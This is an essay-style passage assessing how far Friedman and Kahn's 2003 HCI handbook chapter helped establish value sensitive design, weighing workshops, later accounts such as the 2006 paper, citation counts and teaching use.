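By 2019 the confident claim of the June 2003 draft was gone. Friedman and Hendry write that VSD has no definitive answer on whether universal values exist, how to define them or how they should affect a design, but that it "does nudge designers" towards well-being, dignity and justice, which they call values of a universal nature. It does this mostly by requiring designers to consider everyone a system affects, which in their view extends dignity and moral standing to indirect as well as direct stakeholders.

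VSD's founders seem to have loosened the psychological claim and kept most of the moral one. This combination is easier to defend because it doesn't require evidence from every culture, but it is still a substantive moral position. People who believe that a servant's interests don't count would object to including servants among the stakeholders, even before any values were discussed. Friedman and Hendry acknowledge that VSD isn't neutral.

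They also admit that researchers have mostly used VSD in Western, urban settings. Exceptions include a long-running project in Rwanda on information systems for international justice, which appears in VSD's publication list from 2009. They see work in other cultures as a major opportunity, partly because it could reveal Western assumptions in VSD that its founders have missed. *Eight grand challenges for value sensitive design from the 2016 Lorentz workshop* (Friedman, Harbers and colleagues, 2021) lists "Accounting for Power" and "Framing and Prioritizing Values" among the problems that need sustained research. Both are relevant to who gets to say what a culture values, since the people who speak for a community are often its more powerful members.

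The publisher's description of *Value Sensitive Design, second edition* (Friedman and Hendry, 2026) mentions a new account of VSD as a "formative theory" but doesn't mention universal values. One of the new methods it lists, the values hierarchy, can still help designers compare cultures. It starts with a general value, derives norms from it, and then derives design requirements from the norms. For the plaza camera, privacy might lead to the norm that people can find out when a camera is filming them, and then to a requirement for a sign at every entrance. Two cultures could agree on the value and the norm and still need different signs. If they agreed on the value but not the norm, the designers could see that the disagreement began at the norm.

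## How to judge the chapter's part in bringing value sensitive design into HCI

If the chapter brought VSD into HCI, few HCI researchers should have known of VSD before 2003, and researchers outside Friedman's circle should have started using it soon afterwards. The evidence doesn't support either expectation very well, though the chapter seems to have helped in smaller ways.

### VSD before 2003

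Friedman and Hendry trace VSD's three kinds of investigation (conceptual, technical and empirical) to a 1992 paper in which Friedman and Kahn analysed what agency means in people and in machines. Friedman and Kahn worked out what this implied for moral action and for the technical features of computer systems. They did no empirical work in the paper, but ended by calling for empirical research on people's moral psychology. Friedman is describing her own early work with hindsight, so this account probably makes the development of VSD look more direct than it was.

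The name "value-sensitive design" first appeared in 1996, as the title of an article by Friedman in *Interactions*, a magazine for HCI readers. A year later Friedman published the essay collection that contained the tea example, *Human Values and the Design of Computer Technology*. According to CSLI Publications, its co-publisher, one part of the book was titled "Practicing Value-Sensitive Design". In it, Harry Hochheiser wrote about workplace databases, John Tang about weighing economics against values when eliminating a hardware switch, and John Thomas about universal access within a communications company. Designers could read about VSD in practice six years before the chapter came out.

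Friedman then began to recruit other researchers. In May 1999 she met four others in Washington, DC to set a research agenda for VSD. They were Edward Felten, who worked on the cookie project; the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum; and two prominent HCI researchers, Jonathan Grudin and Terry Winograd. In September 2000 Friedman and Borning held a larger workshop in Seattle, with nearly 30 participants from HCI, participatory design, computer security, philosophy and other fields. The US National Science Foundation paid for both workshops and had been funding VSD since 1998. By then Friedman, Kahn and Borning also had their laboratory at the University of Washington.

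Some of these participants also wrote for the handbook's second edition. According to the contents list on Fishpond, Grudin, who attended both workshops, wrote the opening chapter, and Clifford Nass, who attended the second, co-wrote the chapter on emotion. The handbook's editors may well have given Friedman and Kahn 25 pages because people like these already took the work seriously. If so, the chapter is partly a result of VSD's standing in HCI.

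Still, thirty people at a workshop are a very small part of a field. The handbook could reach students and working designers who had never met Friedman and had no reason to look for a 1997 essay collection.

### What the chapter added

The chapter is on pages 1177–1201 of the handbook's first edition and, in revised form, pages 1241–1266 of the second, according to the lab's Value Sensitive Design publication list. The editors could have dropped it in 2008, so its inclusion in the second edition is modest evidence in its favour. For about nine years, anyone who looked up ethics in the current edition would have found an account of VSD by its founders. The chapter was therefore easy to find, but this doesn't show how many people read it.

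Friedman and Hendry also name the chapter as the first of four "synthetic accounts" of VSD, meaning texts that pull the approach together. These are the four, with page counts for the first three from the publication list:

| Account | Where it appeared | Length | What it offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Human Values, Ethics, and Design" | HCI handbook, 2003 and 2008 | 25 pages, then 26 | An early description of VSD within a wider survey |
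| "Value Sensitive Design" | Encyclopedia of HCI, 2004 | 6 pages | A short entry on VSD alone |
| "Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems" | Book on HCI in management information systems, 2006 | 25 pages | Some theory, three case studies and practical advice |
| "A Survey of Value Sensitive Design Methods" | Journal of HCI surveys, 2017 | 63 pages | Core theory, 14 methods and advice on using them |

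The chapter's lead over the other three accounts is narrower than their dates suggest. Shilton's *Values and Ethics in Human-Computer Interaction* (2018) lists an eight-page University of Washington report from 2002 with the same authors and title as the June 2003 draft. The founders were already writing a separate account of VSD before the chapter appeared, so the chapter was probably not the first account, though it was the first to reach a wide audience.

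Later authors cite the chapter for particular parts of VSD. In a 2014 review of VSD that Friedman and Hendry point to, Janet Davis and Lisa Nathan cite the chapter for the three kinds of investigation, the part of VSD that designers use most. This is good evidence that the chapter served as a reference for the method, but weaker evidence that it spread the method, since Davis and Nathan had both trained at the lab and learned VSD from its inventors.

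In *Enabling Value Sensitive AI Systems through Participatory Design Fictions*, Liao and Muller (2019) proposed finding out what people value by asking them to complete unfinished stories, such as one about parents choosing the features of a robot nanny. They cite the chapter for VSD's list of twelve values, then immediately mention the criticism that the list has a Western bias. They cite the 1996 article for the origin of VSD and a reprint of the 2006 account for the approach in general.

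Muller was not new to VSD either. He had criticised it with Borning in 2012, and he wrote the handbook's chapter on participatory design. A citation from someone who had never been in contact with VSD's founders would be better evidence of the chapter's reach.

Christine Boshuijzen-van Burken's *Value Sensitive Design for autonomous weapon systems* (2023) may come closer. Its abstract on PhilArchive describes VSD as a methodology "developed by Batya Friedman and Peter Kahn (2003)". That date is several years too late, and the description leaves out Borning. But it shows that twenty years later, in a paper well outside HCI, an author could treat the chapter's date as the date of VSD itself.

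### Why the 2006 account matters more

The founders of VSD were the first to suggest that the chapter had not been enough to bring it into HCI. In the June 2003 draft, Friedman and colleagues still saw a need for an overarching account of VSD, and five of the seven works they cited as signs of its growing visibility dated from the 1990s. Their remark about the need shouldn't count for too much, because authors introducing a new paper have a reason to say there is a gap for it to fill. However, two of these three authors had written the chapter, and they evidently didn't think it filled the gap.

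The timing of independent use also counts against the chapter. Every published VSD project that Davis and Nathan found from before 2006 involved someone with strong links to Friedman, such as Kahn, Borning or Nissenbaum. If the chapter had prompted much work elsewhere in HCI, some of it should have appeared by then. But three years is a short time to read a chapter, run a project and publish the results, so the chapter may have prompted some of the independent work that appeared after 2006. It's hard to tell, because by then the 2006 account was available too.

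When later authors introduce VSD, they mostly choose the 2006 account:

- Davis and Nathan's review starts from it and calls it "seminal".
- Brey, who had attended the Seattle workshop, used it to present VSD to readers in computer ethics in 2009.
- *Algorithmic bias and the Value Sensitive Design approach* (2020) draws on the 1997 book for VSD's early history and on the 2006 account for its three kinds of investigation.
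- Gammon, Zolyomi and colleagues (2024), in *Teaching responsible engineering and design through value-sensitive design*, recommend it to teachers and students as "a natural starting place".

The teaching evidence is probably the most useful of these, because it concerns how people first learn about VSD. Gammon and colleagues like the 2006 account because it defines its values for new readers and shows in three detailed examples how technologies affect those values. They base a classroom exercise on the plaza camera, in which students list the office workers, the passers-by and the research team, then write down what each group values and how it might gain or lose. A teacher could build much the same exercise around the chapter's list of values, but would have to look elsewhere for the full case study.

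The 2006 account was also easier to find, especially for readers outside HCI. Publishers reprinted it in a 2008 handbook of information and computer ethics and a 2013 collection on working with scientists and engineers at an early stage, while the chapter stayed in the HCI handbook.

Citations understate how far the chapter's ideas spread. The 2006 account keeps all twelve of the chapter's values, so a student who starts there learns the list without seeing the chapter's title. Citations also can't show which text deserves the credit, since Friedman and Kahn were working on the chapter and the 2002 report at about the same time.

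Citation counts offer limited support for the same conclusion. *Batya Friedman*, a profile on the ranking site Academic Influence, lists 379 citations for the chapter, 994 for the 2006 account, 945 for the 1996 article and 448 for the 1997 book. The counts are undated, and the site lists the 2006 account under 2020, so the exact figures aren't reliable. Even if each count were off by a third, the 2006 account would still have more citations than the chapter (about 660 to 505). The 1997 book's modest lead over the chapter could easily be an error.

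The chapter is missing from the publisher's contents list for the third edition of Routledge's *Human Computer Interaction Handbook*, published in 2012. The second edition had grouped it with chapters on technology transfer, augmented cognition and cost justification. The third edition still has a chapter on each of those subjects, in some form, but none on human values and ethics. Chapters on emotion, cognitive architecture and the digital divide also disappeared, and Routledge doesn't explain any of these changes, so the omission doesn't show what the editors thought of VSD. But new readers of the handbook would no longer come across the chapter.

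If Friedman and Kahn had never written the chapter, VSD would still have had its name, grants, laboratory and a group of well-known HCI researchers who had helped to plan it. The founders would very likely have published the 2006 account anyway, since they already had a version of it in 2002. HCI would have lacked the full review of the four neighbouring approaches, which the founders were still sending readers to in 2006, and for a few years the field's standard handbook would have said much less about VSD. On this evidence, I think the chapter made VSD easier to find and cite, but its founders' other work did more to establish it.

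### VSD since then

Research on values in computing has grown a great deal since 2000, and it is tempting to give the chapter some credit for that. Shilton reports that the number of papers mentioning "human values" in the digital library of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society for computing, rose from 20 in 2000 to 113 in 2010 and more than 210 by 2017. The first two figures come from Borning and Muller. Academic publishing as a whole grows by about 8–9% a year, which gives a baseline for comparison:

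- From 2000 to 2010, growth at that rate would have taken 20 papers to between 43 and 47. The actual figure was 113, or about 19% growth a year.
- From 2010 to 2017, the same rate would have taken 113 papers to between 194 and 207. The actual figure was a little over 210, or about 9% growth a year.

The subject's share therefore grew in the decade when the chapter appeared and has stayed roughly the same since. But the 2006 account, the lab's many project papers and the work of separate research groups all date from the same decade, and two figures for that decade are too few to show whether the rise began before or after 2003. The phrase "human values" is also much broader than VSD. Shilton's survey, which covers 30 years of research and cites the chapter as one of many references, treats VSD as one part of a history that includes philosophy of technology and social studies of science.

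Other signs of success reflect VSD as a whole rather than the chapter alone. Five people met in 1999, and 41 met in November 2016 at a five-day workshop in Leiden, which Friedman, Harbers and colleagues organised so that researchers could agree on the challenges for the next decade. The organisers included Jeroen van den Hoven of Delft University of Technology, whom Friedman and Hendry credit with leading VSD's integration into European research. Most of this growth came after the 2006 account, and the later workshops built on a community that had begun to form before the chapter.

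Friedman and Hendry's 2019 book has since replaced the chapter as the main explanation of VSD. It has a chapter each on theory, method and applications, and the method chapter expands the 2017 survey. The second edition came out in 2026 with 40% new material, according to the lab's Value Sensitive Design home page. It adds five methods, for a total of 22, and three areas of application, for a total of 13. The new methods include data statements, in which researchers document the language data behind a computer system, and Diverse Voices, which brings under-represented groups into the drafting of technology policy. The new edition also has eight practical teaching studios and 16 Envisioning Cards, which prompt designers to think about stakeholders, values and long-term effects. A designer who wants to practise VSD would do better to start with the new edition than with the 2003 chapter.
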